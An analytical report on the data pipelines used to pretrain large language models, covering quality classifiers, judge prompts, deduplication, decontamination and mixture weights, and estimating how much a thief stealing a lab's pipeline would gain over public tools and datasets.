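Reflection AI first tested the two best-known public classifiers on a small set of web pages that staff had picked by hand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes each page as clearly good or clearly bad, though many were deceptive, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The company measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random good page above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance. DataComp-LM's classifier reached 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52, so Reflection AI built its own.

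The classifier started with a judge, a strong language model with a handwritten prompt that decides whether a page is worth keeping. Staff tuned the prompt mainly on examples outside the hand-picked set to avoid fitting it to those pages. The finished judge's agreement with the labels on the hand-picked set had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what two graders would reach by chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If half the pages in the set were good, 0.82 would mean the same verdict on 91% of them.

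The company then selected several hundred thousand pages, from a sample of 522 million documents, for the judge to label. It balanced them by format, topic and the score of an older in-house classifier. The best selection was a core of pages in their natural proportions, plus extra pages in rare formats and extra pages that the older classifier had rated as middling or good. A plausible reason is that most random web pages are obvious junk, which can't help a classifier learn to rank the better ones. Reflection AI trained two classifiers on the labels, a fastText model and a small model of its own whose design it has not published.

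| Test | DataComp-LM's fastText | FineWeb-Edu | fastText on Reflection's labels | Reflection's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on unseen web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The last row shows how closely each classifier's ranking matches that of another in-house judge model, which compared pages in pairs. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

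These tests favour Reflection AI's classifiers. This is clearest in the first row, where the same judge supplied both the answers and the labels used to train the two in-house classifiers. The other two tests don't reuse those labels, but the company's staff chose the hand-picked pages and its own judge model ranked the hundred. All three tests measure how closely a classifier matches Reflection AI's idea of quality, and the public classifiers were designed for other purposes. Hugging Face built its classifier to find school-level teaching material, so it wouldn't be expected to rate a good product review highly.

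The training ablation is better evidence, since a language model's loss doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a page. Each classifier sorted the same English web corpus into tiers. The company then repeated the tiers on the same schedule and trained models of increasing size, so only the ranking of the pages differed between runs. On held-out general web text, Reflection AI's classifier achieved 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DataComp-LM's, averaged over model sizes. A developer who used the public classifier would need about 35% more compute to reach the same loss on such text. The company treats a difference of 5% as noise.

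Even this test was not entirely neutral. Reflection AI matched the schedule to its own final design, which spreads training over many tiers, while Li's team built its classifier for a single cut at the top 10%. The held-out text was also the company's own. If it contains an unusually large share of the kinds of page the judge rates highly, the gain would be smaller on other text.

### How concentrated is the know-how?

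Reflection AI reports "several hundred thousand" labels, and 300,000 is a fair reading of that. At about 5 kilobytes for each document and its grade, they take up 1.5 gigabytes. That is close to the size of Hugging Face's set of labels, and the 44-terabyte FineWeb corpus is about 29,000 times as large. Each labelled page influenced the filtering of about 50 million tokens in Beam's general English pool.

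The prompt used to generate the labels is even smaller. Hugging Face's is about 2 kilobytes, and anyone with it and a suitable judge model could produce similar labels. If each request contained a 1,250-token page, the prompt and a short justification, labelling 300,000 pages would take about half a billion tokens. That is less than one part in 25,000 of the pool that the classifier then scores.

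These ratios show how little data a thief would have to take, but they overstate what the thief would gain. The classifier is worth stealing only if it beats the public ones, and one that works well on one lab's text may work less well on other text.

### Would a stolen classifier work on other text?

Hugging Face's classifier seems to work on pages from different years. Its labels all came from one 2024 snapshot, yet it picked useful pages from 96 snapshots going back to 2013. But every page had gone through the same parser and heuristic rules, so this doesn't show how well the classifier would work on pages processed differently.

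Reflection AI's tests suggest that a classifier loses more of its usefulness when it is moved from one project to another. On the company's web text, the scores from DataComp-LM's classifier had almost no relation to the reference ranking. This is partly because the two projects have different purposes. A classifier that only has to find the best tenth of the pages can order the rest badly without harm, but Reflection AI needs a reliable order over the whole range because it gives different tiers different weights. The company still attaches the public score to each page at the start of its pipeline, as one of several quality signals.

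A fastText classifier trained on English can hardly transfer to other languages, since a German page, for example, contains few of the words the classifier learned. Messmer and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, partly to keep the biases of one language out of the data for another. For most languages they used 80,000 good examples, from sources such as exam questions, chat conversations and instructions with answers, and 80,000 random web pages as bad ones. They ran tests in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish. The best method overall, ahead of fastText, was a small neural network on top of XLM-RoBERTa, a model that handles 100 languages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data matched the MMLU score of the unfiltered baseline with as little as 15% of the training tokens.

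Cutoffs also had to change with the language. The team kept 10% of documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, because a stricter cut would have left too little text. The method worked in other languages, but each needed its own classifier and settings. A thief who wanted a multilingual model would have to steal a classifier for each language or train the missing ones.

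A less obvious obstacle is that the thief's extraction software may differ from the lab's. If the lab's parser preserves equations and the thief's drops them, a classifier that learned to associate equations with good pages would underrate the thief's copies. Leftover navigation menus could lower scores in the same way. fastText is probably more exposed to this than a model that reads words in context, because every stray word pair changes the average. Neither Li's team nor Reflection AI reports testing the same classifier on the output of different parsers, so the size of the loss is unknown. A thief who took the whole pipeline would have the lab's parser and avoid most of the problem.

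### Weights, labels or prompts

The classifier's weights are the most convenient item to steal. A thief could immediately use them to score public crawls, at a trivial cost compared with a training run. But the weights are hard to adapt to another parser, another language or a new kind of text.

Labels are more flexible, since the thief could train any kind of classifier on them. Reflection AI's results suggest that they also account for much of the value. DataComp-LM's classifier and the first of Reflection AI's two are both fastText models, so the difference between them comes mostly from their training examples. On the ranking of 100 pages, changing the examples raised the score from 0.017 to 0.687, and changing to the company's own model added another 0.191. On the hand-picked pages, the model added more (0.167) than the examples did (0.098). The labels alone would therefore have given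 a thief a large part of the improvement.

The prompt is arguably worth more than either, as long as the thief has a good judge to run it on. The thief could use it to label text from any parser, and text in other languages if the judge is multilingual. Judges are easy to get. Hugging Face used a model that anyone can download, and Meituan used one that anyone could pay for. But staff tune a prompt for a particular model, so its labels could agree less with the reference labels on a different one.

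Judge prompts also affect more of the pipeline than the quality classifier. Reflection AI wrote one for each subject and had its judges score thousands of pages per subject from 0 to 4. These scores were the basis for the ranking of candidate filter rules described earlier. For each rule $F$, the company calculated an efficiency

$$e(F) = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{keep}} - \bar{q}}{r}$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average score of the text before the rule, $\bar{q}_{\text{keep}}$ is the average of the text that survives it, and $r$ is the share of tokens that the rule removes. With invented numbers, a rule that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average from 1.5 to 1.6 has an efficiency of 1.0. One that removes half the tokens and raises the average to 1.7 has an efficiency of only 0.4. The company used the same procedure to build quality classifiers for STEM text and code, and a similar one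 to find uninformative pages in scanned PDF documents. A thief with the prompts could repeat all of this on new data.

The thief's saving depends on how much of the training mixture the classifier affects. The 35% gain applies to general web text, and English web pages make up 35% of Beam's training tokens. Mathematics pages skip this stage, and code pages are removed only if they score low and also break a heuristic rule. The saving over the whole mixture would probably be well below 35%, and it would be smaller still if the thief could use a better public classifier than DataComp-LM's.

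To improve on the stolen classifier, a thief would also need a way to tell which prompts are better. Reflection AI can test them quickly on hand-picked pages, and its ablation records show that success on those tests correlated with better models.

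## What do deduplication, decontamination and mixture weights add?

How often a model is trained on a page depends on the page's quality score, the number of copies in the corpus, and the mixture weights that the lab gives each source and quality tier. Deduplication reduces the number of copies, while decontamination mainly keeps the lab's measurements accurate.

### How the software finds copies

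Exact hashing, the method that takes the least compute, keeps one document for each distinct hash. Hashes are numbers, and texts that differ by even one character almost always get unrelated hashes. *Olmo 3* reports that this step alone removed 67% of the web documents that had passed Ai2's rules. Li and colleagues at Meituan removed exact copies right after the language check and kept 22.4% of 184.9 billion documents.

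Exact hashing misses a copy whose date or footer has changed. MinHash catches most of these. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping word sequences, five words long in FineWeb. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. Billions of documents form too many pairs to compute $s$ for each one, so MinHash estimates it from fingerprints. It hashes every sequence in a document and keeps the smallest result. Each distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to give the smallest hash, and the documents' smallest hashes match if they share that sequence, so the chance of a match is $s$.

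The software repeats this with many hash functions, then divides the results into $b$ bands of $r$ values each. Two documents match if all $r$ values agree in at least one band. The chance of agreement in a given band is $s^r$, so the chance of a match is

$$P(s) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8 for FineWeb. At a similarity of 0.75, $s^8$ is about 0.10, so all 14 bands fail with a probability of about $0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$, and the pair matches 77% of the time. At a similarity of 0.5, $s^8$ is about 0.004 and the pair matches only 5% of the time. The table applies the formula to FineWeb's settings and to those of two other projects. (The DataComp-LM paper gives FineWeb's setting as 14 bands of 9, but FineWeb's own paper says 8.)

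| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | DataComp-LM's tests (93 of 15) | RefinedWeb (450 of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's deduplication settings separate copies from merely similar pages more sharply than FineWeb's, but they need 9,000 hash functions, 80 times as many. Hugging Face judged the reduced computation worth the extra errors near the threshold.

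Teams also treat matches differently. FineWeb accepts every match without further checks. If documents A and B both match C, all three belong to one cluster, and the software keeps one of them at random. Ai2 first checks the true similarity of each pair in a cluster, then keeps the most recently crawled copy. Reflection AI, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, counts the tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. It then keeps the copy that comes from the preferred source or has higher quality. It skips this check for some very long documents and very repetitive clusters, and accepts that it will lose some pages that are not copies.

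Li and colleagues used a Bloom filter for DataComp-LM's final dataset because it scales more easily to very large corpora. A Bloom filter is a compact record of what the software has already processed, made up of a long row of bits, all 0 at first, and a few hash functions. To record a sequence of words, the software hashes it with each function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it hashes the sequence the same way and checks the bits at those positions. If any bit is still 0, the sequence is new. If all are 1, the software has probably processed it before. The filter never misses a repeat, but it sometimes mistakes a new sequence for one because other sequences have set the same bits.

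Making such mistakes rarer takes more memory. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, an error rate of one in a trillion would take 6.5 terabytes, so Li's team accepted a rate of 1%. This does little harm because the software deletes a paragraph or document only if over 80% of its 13-token sequences are already in the filter. If 60 of a document's 100 sequences are true repeats, the chance that errors push it past 80% is less than one in 100 million. The software compares each document with everything it has processed so far, so it can also remove a page pieced together from many sources, which MinHash would keep.

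At first the software checked paragraphs as short as 5 tokens, so it deleted short lines that many pages share, such as an ingredient in a recipe. When the team raised the minimum to 13 tokens and changed nothing else, the MMLU score of a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 25.0% to 28.7%, while CORE fell by 0.3 points. Anyone with the code has this setting but may not know why it is 13.

Neither MinHash nor a Bloom filter reliably catches pages that share a template but few exact phrases. Meituan found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages, for instance salary calculators for each US state, with duplication rates as high as 99.96%. It looks for them by comparing embeddings, but specialist pages on one subject also have similar embeddings because they share a vocabulary, so a single close match isn't enough to remove a page. Each match adds points, up to 8 for the closest,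 and the software removes a page only when its total passes 10. Among the closest matches, this cut the rate of wrong removals from 37.5% to 28.0%.

### The gain from deduplication

DataComp-LM's ablations suggest a modest gain from removing copies. The paper trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on differently deduplicated versions of 76 billion tokens of filtered web text. Deduplicating with a Bloom filter raised the CORE score by 1.6 points over no deduplication. A three-step pipeline did equally well, using exact hashing, MinHash and a suffix array, which is a sorted index of the whole corpus that shows which long passages occur more than once. But exact hashing alone gained 0.9 points, MinHash alone gained 0.8, and the two together gained 0.1. This pattern is hard to explain except by random variation nearly as large as the gains.

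Small tests also understate the problem of duplicates, because a small sample of a repetitive corpus contains few repeats. Penedo and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a 20-trillion-token corpus made of 100 copies of the same 200 billion tokens. Nearly every document in a random sample of a billion tokens would be unique, but in a sample of a trillion, most documents would occur several times. Hugging Face therefore tested deduplication on runs of 350 billion tokens instead of its usual 28 billion. A thief who wanted to check a deduplication setting would have to pay for similarly long runs.

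### Copies from different crawls

At first, Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face used MinHash to remove duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, starting with the most recent and working backwards. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total. Surprisingly, models trained on this text did little better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in.

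To find out why, the team compared the 31 billion tokens that had survived in a 2013 snapshot with 171 billion tokens drawn from the text that the software had removed from it. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. A likely explanation is that useful pages stay online for years, so the software removed their 2013 copies as duplicates of later ones, but kept junk that soon disappeared because it had no later copy.

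The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on them did as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. Four lighter methods of removing copies across snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address, gave worse results than separate deduplication. Hugging Face derived its candidate filters from the two versions of the 2013 snapshot, using one as the better text and the other as the worse.

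DataComp-LM reports a similar result. Li and colleagues split their text into 100 shards and deduplicated each one separately. The resulting dataset produced better models than the public datasets they compared it with, even though a MinHash pass over the whole dataset would remove 85% of its 3.2 billion documents. They suggest that duplicates do harm only in large numbers, or that deduplicating everything together discards many good documents.

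Ai2 and Reflection AI nevertheless remove copies far more thoroughly. Ai2 looks for exact copies across its whole web pool and near copies within 32 large shards. It then deletes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This last step removed another 14% of the text. Reflection AI searches for copies within each source and then across the entire mixture. *Olmo 3* explains Ai2's approach by citing earlier research, which found that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better and that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Ai2 chose to give up the number of copies as a sign of quality and to repeat pages later only if its classifier rates them highly.

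The two approaches conflict less than they appear to. Under FineWeb's method, a page that appears in forty snapshots can enter the dataset forty times, so repeated crawling acts as a crude quality weight. Removing the duplicates and then sampling evenly, as Hugging Face did in its first test, removes that weight without replacing it. A lab with a good classifier can replace it with a better one. This is an inference, since Hugging Face's test did not include a classifier. If it is right, a thief who copied only the deduplication code of a lab like Reflection AI and sampled evenly from the output could end up with text as poor as the text from Hugging Face's first test.

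### Decontamination

Most decontamination software looks for overlapping sequences of tokens, as Reflection AI's 30% rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* does. A 60-token exam question has 48 sequences of 13 tokens, so the rule excludes a document that contains at least 15 of them. A document reaches that threshold by copying 27 consecutive tokens of the question, or about 20 words.

The company measures the share of the test item that appears in the document. A 10,000-token forum thread that quotes a whole question contains 100% of the question's sequences, but they make up only about 0.5% of the thread's sequences. Measuring the share of the document that comes from the test could therefore easily miss the overlap.

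This method can't detect paraphrases or translations, and it misses items shorter than 13 tokens because they contain no 13-token sequence to match. Reflection AI adds stronger checks for midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that concentrates on skills such as programming. It compares embeddings to find possible paraphrases of programming problems, then uses a language model to judge whether the solution to a training problem would also solve a test problem after only mechanical changes.

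Decontamination affects a tiny part of the corpus. Li and colleagues searched for MMLU questions that appeared with one of their answer options, and flagged 0.007% of documents in their own dataset and 0.009% in FineWeb-Edu. Many of these were false alarms, because the team had designed the search to miss as little as possible. Removing the matches did not lower the model's MMLU score, as noted earlier, and removing so few documents doesn't make a model noticeably better at anything.

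Decontamination helps a lab make better decisions about its pipeline. If test questions leak into only one version of the corpus, the model trained on that version scores higher, and the lab may adopt a worse pipeline. Leaked validation text would distort measurements of compute efficiency in the same way, since the model would be predicting passages it had already trained on. Reflection AI therefore decontaminates against its validation sets as well as its tests. Even if a lab removed every leaked passage, its team could still gradually fit its choices to the tests it looks at most. To guard against this, Ai2 set aside four benchmarks and didn't run them on Olmo 3 until the model was finished.

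The decontamination code is worth very little to a thief who only wants to train one model with the stolen pipeline. If he skipped it, his model would be about as good, though its benchmark scores would be less trustworthy. The collections that the code checks against are worth more, because they include the private validation sets on which the lab measures its published gains. A thief who had these sets and enough compute could fit the same loss curves and continue the lab's experiments. Otherwise, he would have to build his own tests before he could improve the data.

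### Repeat rates

After deduplication, each page occurs about once, and the lab can decide how often the model should read it. Ai2's method, which *Olmo 3* calls quality-aware upsampling, sets a repeat rate for each quality tier. Reflection AI adopted it for its twenty tiers of English web text, which hold equal numbers of tokens. If the corpus has $U$ tokens and the model reads tier $i$ on average $r_i$ times, the number of training tokens is

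$$T = \frac{U}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} r_i$$

An ordinary filter is a special case in which $r_i$ is the same for every tier that passes and zero for the rest. Upsampling lets the rate fall gradually from the best tier to the worst. *Olmo 3* reports that upsampling beat a flat filter in tests with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Ai2's final mix contains 4.5 trillion tokens of web text from a pool of 8.1 trillion, but it includes at most a third of the web documents and repeats the better ones.

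The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection AI divided the choice into two parts. The company began with the test described earlier, in which the best number of tiers grew from three to six with the size of the model. Each run sampled its tiers evenly, so a run with fewer tiers repeated each page more often. On the final run's budget, the model would read each page 4.5 times with three tiers and 2.25 times with six. Larger models may learn more from each reading and so gain less from repeats. The company extrapolated when it kept nine tiers for Beam, and it had not shown that number to be best.

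Reflection AI then kept the nine tiers fixed and tried several curves. The best one caps the repeat rate at about 2, lowers it exponentially for the weaker tiers, and averages about 1.5. The company has not published the exact values, but these invented rates fit that description: 2.0 for the top three tiers, then 1.73, 1.50, 1.30, 1.13, 0.98 and 0.85. At these rates, the top three tiers supply 44% of the English web training tokens, compared with 33% under even sampling. Reflection AI's curve gave about 10% more compute efficiency than even sampling. That is twice the difference the company treats as noise, but much less than the 35% it gained by replacing DataComp-LM's classifier with its own.

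### Shares of each source

A lab also has to decide how much of the training run to give to web text, code, scientific papers and so on. Beam's mixture, in trillions of tokens, was as follows:

| Source | Unique tokens | Training tokens | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.52 | 8.33 | 35.0% | 1.51 |
| Web text in other languages | 1.67 | 1.19 | 5.0% | 0.71 |
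| Code | 3.65 | 8.44 | 35.5% | 2.32 |
| STEM | 2.69 | 5.68 | 23.9% | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| Total | 13.73 | 23.80 | 100% | 1.73 |

Code and STEM together make up 46% of the unique tokens but 59% of the training tokens. This reflects the company's aim of building a model for programming and long tasks that involve using tools.

Ai2 also repeated its technical text most. In *Olmo 3*, about 4.5 passes over 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages produce 152 billion tokens in the final mix, and code is repeated three times. If a source is too small to affect a run of trillions of tokens, Ai2 leaves it out of pretraining and saves it for midtraining, however good it is. A developer with a shorter run could choose a different size threshold.

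Li and colleagues found that the best shares also depend on how good the web text is. They replaced a third of several web datasets with Wikipedia, books, code, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites. This raised CORE by 2.2 points with C4, the weakest web dataset, but lowered it by 1.6 points with their own carefully filtered web text. Each extra source still lowered the score after they filtered it with the same classifier. CORE excludes much of what code and mathematics are good for, and the team admits that its models are weak in both, so the result doesn't show that a lab should leave out code or mathematics. But a thief who applied a lab's shares to better or worse web text could no longer assume that they were right.

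Both companies set their weights by source and quality tier, whereas Li and colleagues at Meituan weight individual pages. Their selection score adds a page's diversity to its value as content. A separate score for writing quality uses a harmonic mean, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for one severe flaw. Meituan's sampling then further favours the top-scoring pages. Because a page's diversity depends on all the other pages in the pool, a copied selection score would be out of date once the thief's pool differed from Meituan's.

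### Settings that another trainer could reuse

The settings differ in how far they depend on the lab that chose them:

| Setting | Useful to another trainer? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bands and sequence length for MinHash | Yes | Mostly the definition of a near copy |
| 13-token minimum and 80% threshold for the Bloom filter | Yes, for similar text | How much of the text consists of short lists |
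| Amount of text to deduplicate together | Partly | Size of the pool, and whether quality weights follow |
| Thresholds for similar meaning | Only with the same embedding model | How that model spreads out its scores |
| 13-token, 30% decontamination rule | Yes | The test sets the trainer wants to protect |
| Number of quality tiers to keep | No | Model size, run length and the classifier |
| Shape of the repeat-rate curve | Partly | Ratio of training tokens to good text |
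| Share of each source | No | Goals, stock of each source and quality of the web text |

DataComp-LM split 70 terabytes of text into 100 shards for deduplication because ten shards had worked well on 7 terabytes. The shard size, about 700 gigabytes, is the setting that carries over to other pools. In Li's tests, one pass of the Bloom filter removed 29% of a pool of 114 billion tokens and 46% of a pool of 569 billion. A thief who split a much smaller pool into 100 shards would therefore leave in many duplicates that the lab's own run would have removed.

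The source shares depend most on the thief's own data and compute. Suppose he copied Beam's mixture for a run of the same length but had only 1 trillion tokens of good code instead of 3.65 trillion. To give code its 35% share, he would have to train on all of it more than eight times, well beyond the handful of repeats after which returns fall quickly. If he had all of Beam's text but only a tenth of its compute, the same share would use less than a quarter of the code, and he could keep only the best of it. In both cases he would need new ablations to find the right share, even with the lab's exact numbers.

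## How much of this know-how is already public?

A thief who steals a lab's pipeline gains only the parts that are not already free to download. Public software covers every stage from extraction to mixing. A few projects have released whole training corpora along with the code that made them, and some companies describe their pipelines at length without releasing the code.

### Open toolkits

Five free toolkits cover most of what a developer needs.

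| Toolkit | What it does | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| datatrove (Hugging Face) | Extraction, heuristic filters, deduplication, conversion to tokens | Comes with the script for FineWeb |
| NeMo Curator (NVIDIA) | Heuristic filters, quality classifiers, deduplication | Runs the heaviest steps on graphics chips |
| Data-Juicer (Alibaba) | Cleaning, filtering and deduplication of text, images, audio and video | Users chain ready-made operations in a configuration file |
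| Dolma toolkit (Ai2) | Tagging, deduplication, mixing, conversion to tokens | Stores the scores apart from the text |
| DataComp-LM's code | Heuristic filters, the fastText classifier, deduplication with a Bloom filter | Also trains and tests a model on the result |

Keeping scores separate from the text lets a team score billions of pages once, which is slow, and then quickly compare many thresholds. Reflection AI works in a similar way. An appendix to the *Beam Model Technical Report* defines about 40 signals that the company attaches to every web page before filtering, from the share of curly brackets to the number of times "lorem ipsum" appears.

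The toolkits supply operations, but users have to choose most of the settings. Hugging Face's script and DataComp-LM's code are exceptions because they include the thresholds used to build datasets of known quality. But both recipes date from 2024, and Meituan and Reflection AI have since found that similar rules discard a lot of good technical text.

### Projects that publish the data as well

Ai2 released Olmo 3 with its training data, so anyone can check a pipeline setting against the text it produced. Marin posts its experiments online as it goes, including the failed ones that a code repository usually omits.

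*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens and released with the complete training data. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the run took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly one and a half times as many as Beam's. Fully open projects therefore no longer lack scale, at least compared with a company like Reflection AI.

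The K2 corpus also gives a rough idea of how much filtered text is public. The team counts most sources in words. The table converts these counts to tokens, assuming 0.75 words per token for prose and, generously, 0.25 for code. Figures are in trillions of unique tokens.

| Source | K2-V2 (public) | Beam (private) |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.28 | 0.30 |
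| Code | about 1.1 at most | 3.65 |

The public stock of code is much smaller, although Beam's figure includes some web pages about programming. The amounts of English web text are similar, but their quality probably differs. Reflection AI's 5.5 trillion tokens are the higher-quality part of a pool of 14.9 trillion, whereas the K2 team's 4.7 trillion are everything that remained after its filtering rules and deduplication. The team's selection of the best pages, about 22% of the documents, contains 0.9 trillion tokens.

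For general web text, the K2 team judges quality without a classifier. It removes copies across all 99 snapshots, then repeats pages in training according to how many copies the crawls contained, because a page that stays online for years tends to be good. FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, which also gives such pages extra weight, but as a side effect. The K2 team calls the number of copies an indirect sign of quality. A plain count would favour legal boilerplate, since the team's analysis found that groups of a thousand or more near-identical documents usually consist of template text such as disclaimers.

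K2-V2's developers claim that it is the strongest fully open model, outperforming Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approaching the larger Qwen3-235B. Alibaba released the weights of both Qwen models but not their training data. Qwen2.5-72B was more than a year old when K2-V2 appeared. DataComp-LM's 7-billion-parameter model came within 2.5 points of Llama 3 8B on MMLU after training on about a sixth as many tokens. On this evidence, a fully open project can match a good closed-data model of the same size, but with a delay.

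### A company pipeline built from public parts

JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, built its pipeline partly with open-source tools. It pretrained the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) on 20.7 trillion tokens, almost as many as Reflection AI used for Beam. JD extracts text from Common Crawl's WARC files with Trafilatura, then runs its heuristic filters in datatrove. The filters include a blocklist, a language check that keeps English and Chinese, and repetition filters.

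JD added several modules of its own to datatrove. One detects more kinds of personal data than the standard version. Another exempts whitelisted word sequences from decontamination, which had been deleting too much text. The whitelist presumably contains common phrases that also occur in test questions. JD also trained a BERT-based classifier to find content that its policies prohibit.

After deduplication, JD uses two models fine-tuned from Alibaba's open Qwen family. One removes advertisements and menus line by line, and the other scores each page on qualities such as factual accuracy and density of information. For source code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model grades each sample ten times. JD keeps the lowest grade, to guard against a lucky high score, and trains a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the result. JD also uses public software to convert its tens of millions of PDFs to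 text.

JD describes most of its additions in a sentence or two, so readers can copy the ideas but have to build the modules themselves. The model is small, with 2.7 billion active parameters, and JD claims competitive results only for its size class. JD's report is good evidence that public tools can handle a corpus of this size, but it doesn't show that they would meet the needs of a lab training a far larger model.

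### A small model in place of the rules

Heuristic filters are the oldest part of the public know-how, and many of their decisions are wrong. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a strong open model from OpenAI to judge 5,000 web pages. Depending on the rule, the model rated 31% to 65% of the pages that standard filters drop as worth keeping.

The Carnegie Mellon University team replaced both the parser and the rules with a single 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary software first converts a page's HTML to plain text and numbers every line. The model lists the lines that are not main content, such as menus and footers. It then keeps the remaining text as it is, removes more lines or phrases, deletes the whole page, or rewrites it. Unless it rewrites the page, the model outputs only short instructions about what to remove, which reduces computation and preserves the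 original wording.

The team trained the model on about 1.4 million examples produced by three other models. Dripper, a small model built for extraction, marked the main content. Qwen3.8-27B decided whether to keep, edit or delete each page. If a deleted page still had some educational value according to Hugging Face's classifier, RePro rewrote it. Rewrites made up only 0.1% of these examples, so the team ran a second round of training on 131,000 examples, 30% of them rewrites.

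For the comparison, each method cleaned the same 18 million pages from DataComp-LM's pool. Yu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on each result, for 8.2, 28.8 and 55.9 billion tokens, and scored them on CORE.

| Cleaning method | Unique tokens left (billions) | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after extraction | 17.7 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4's rules | 5.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
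| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| UltraX, a model that edits pages | 10.8 | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra, a system of three models | 13.6 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

C4's rules did worse than no rules in the two longer runs. They kept so little text that the longest run repeated it 11 times, so the table's results partly reflect how much text each method keeps. ReScraper did best even though the longest run repeated its text 7.5 times.

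ReScraper's lead over its best rival is only 0.7 to 1.2 points, so it needs checking. At the smallest size, the team ran ReScraper and UltraX with five random seeds each, and ReScraper's worst run beat UltraX's best. They did not repeat the runs at the larger sizes. The team also chose the final version of ReScraper from several variants by their CORE scores with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The other variants scored between 25.4 and 26.6, so choosing another would have cut the lead at that size to less than half a point or erased it. The chosen version also won at the other two sizes, which makes it less likely that the result comes from picking a lucky variant.

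These tests compare cleaning methods without applying a quality classifier afterwards. A classifier might narrow the differences between them, just as later filters seem to make up for a looser parser.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for a large developer. Labelling and training took about 640 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, and cleaning the 18 million pages took another 494. That is about a third of what Dripper alone or DataOrchestra needed, but 2.7 times as much as UltraX. At that cleaning rate, one monthly Common Crawl snapshot would take about 59,000 hours. The 97 billion distinct pages behind Beam would take about 2.7 million hours, roughly four-fifths as many chip-hours as Beam's 21.9-day pretraining run, though on older chips. A developer working at that scale would probably first run filters that need less computing, then use ReScraper only on the remaining pages.

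The model, its training data and its code are public, which makes Reflection AI's private parser less valuable. In one of Yu's examples, Resiliparse merges the cells of an aircraft data table into a single string of digits, while ReScraper keeps the columns apart. In another, ReScraper recovers a bulleted list that Resiliparse drops. But the examples don't cover mathematics or code, which Reflection AI's parser may still preserve better.

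### What Beam's report leaves out

The *Beam Model Technical Report* is one of the more detailed accounts of a commercial pipeline. It gives the peak learning rate to nine significant figures, but for web data it mostly describes procedures and leaves out what they produced.

| Part of the pipeline | What Reflection AI published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pages | The total, 245 billion, from outside providers and part of Common Crawl | The providers' names and share, and how it chose the Common Crawl part |
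| Parser | Its purpose | The software |
| Sorting by subject | The order of subjects and the training method | The classifiers and their thresholds |
| Heuristic filters | The signals, the search procedure and the amount of text removed | The chosen rules |
| Judge models | Their tasks, and one judge's agreement with hand-picked pages | The models' names and the prompts |
| Quality classifier | The sampling method and test results | The labels, the design and the weights |
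| Near-copy removal | The sequence of steps | The similarity threshold |
| PDF documents | The checks after conversion, with several thresholds | The source of the PDFs and the name of the model that reads them |
| Decontamination | The exact rule | The in-house test and validation sets |
| Mixture | The shares of five broad categories | The shares of individual sources |

The table's entry on PDF documents covers a large fraction of Reflection AI's training corpus, according to the company. A model transcribes an image of each page into structured text, but it sometimes repeats the same text, especially on blurred or blank pages. The company built a detector that catches 99.3% of the severe cases and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean pages. Reflection AI discards a document if more than 10% of its pages contain repetition, or if the transcription model's average confidence is below 0.8.

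These details are specific enough to copy, but the company gives no figures for how much they matter. It says only that better document quality and processing brought gains comparable to those from more data, especially in mathematics and science. A thief with the ablation records would know the size of the gain and which checks produced it.

A team could rebuild most of the withheld items, but it would take a lot of work. With a strong judge model, the team could follow the published methods to make its own classifier and filter rules. It would need skill to choose the hand-picked pages for testing the judge, and ablations to choose among the resulting classifiers. A stolen copy would save that work. But the team could not recreate the outside providers' crawls from the published method or the code.

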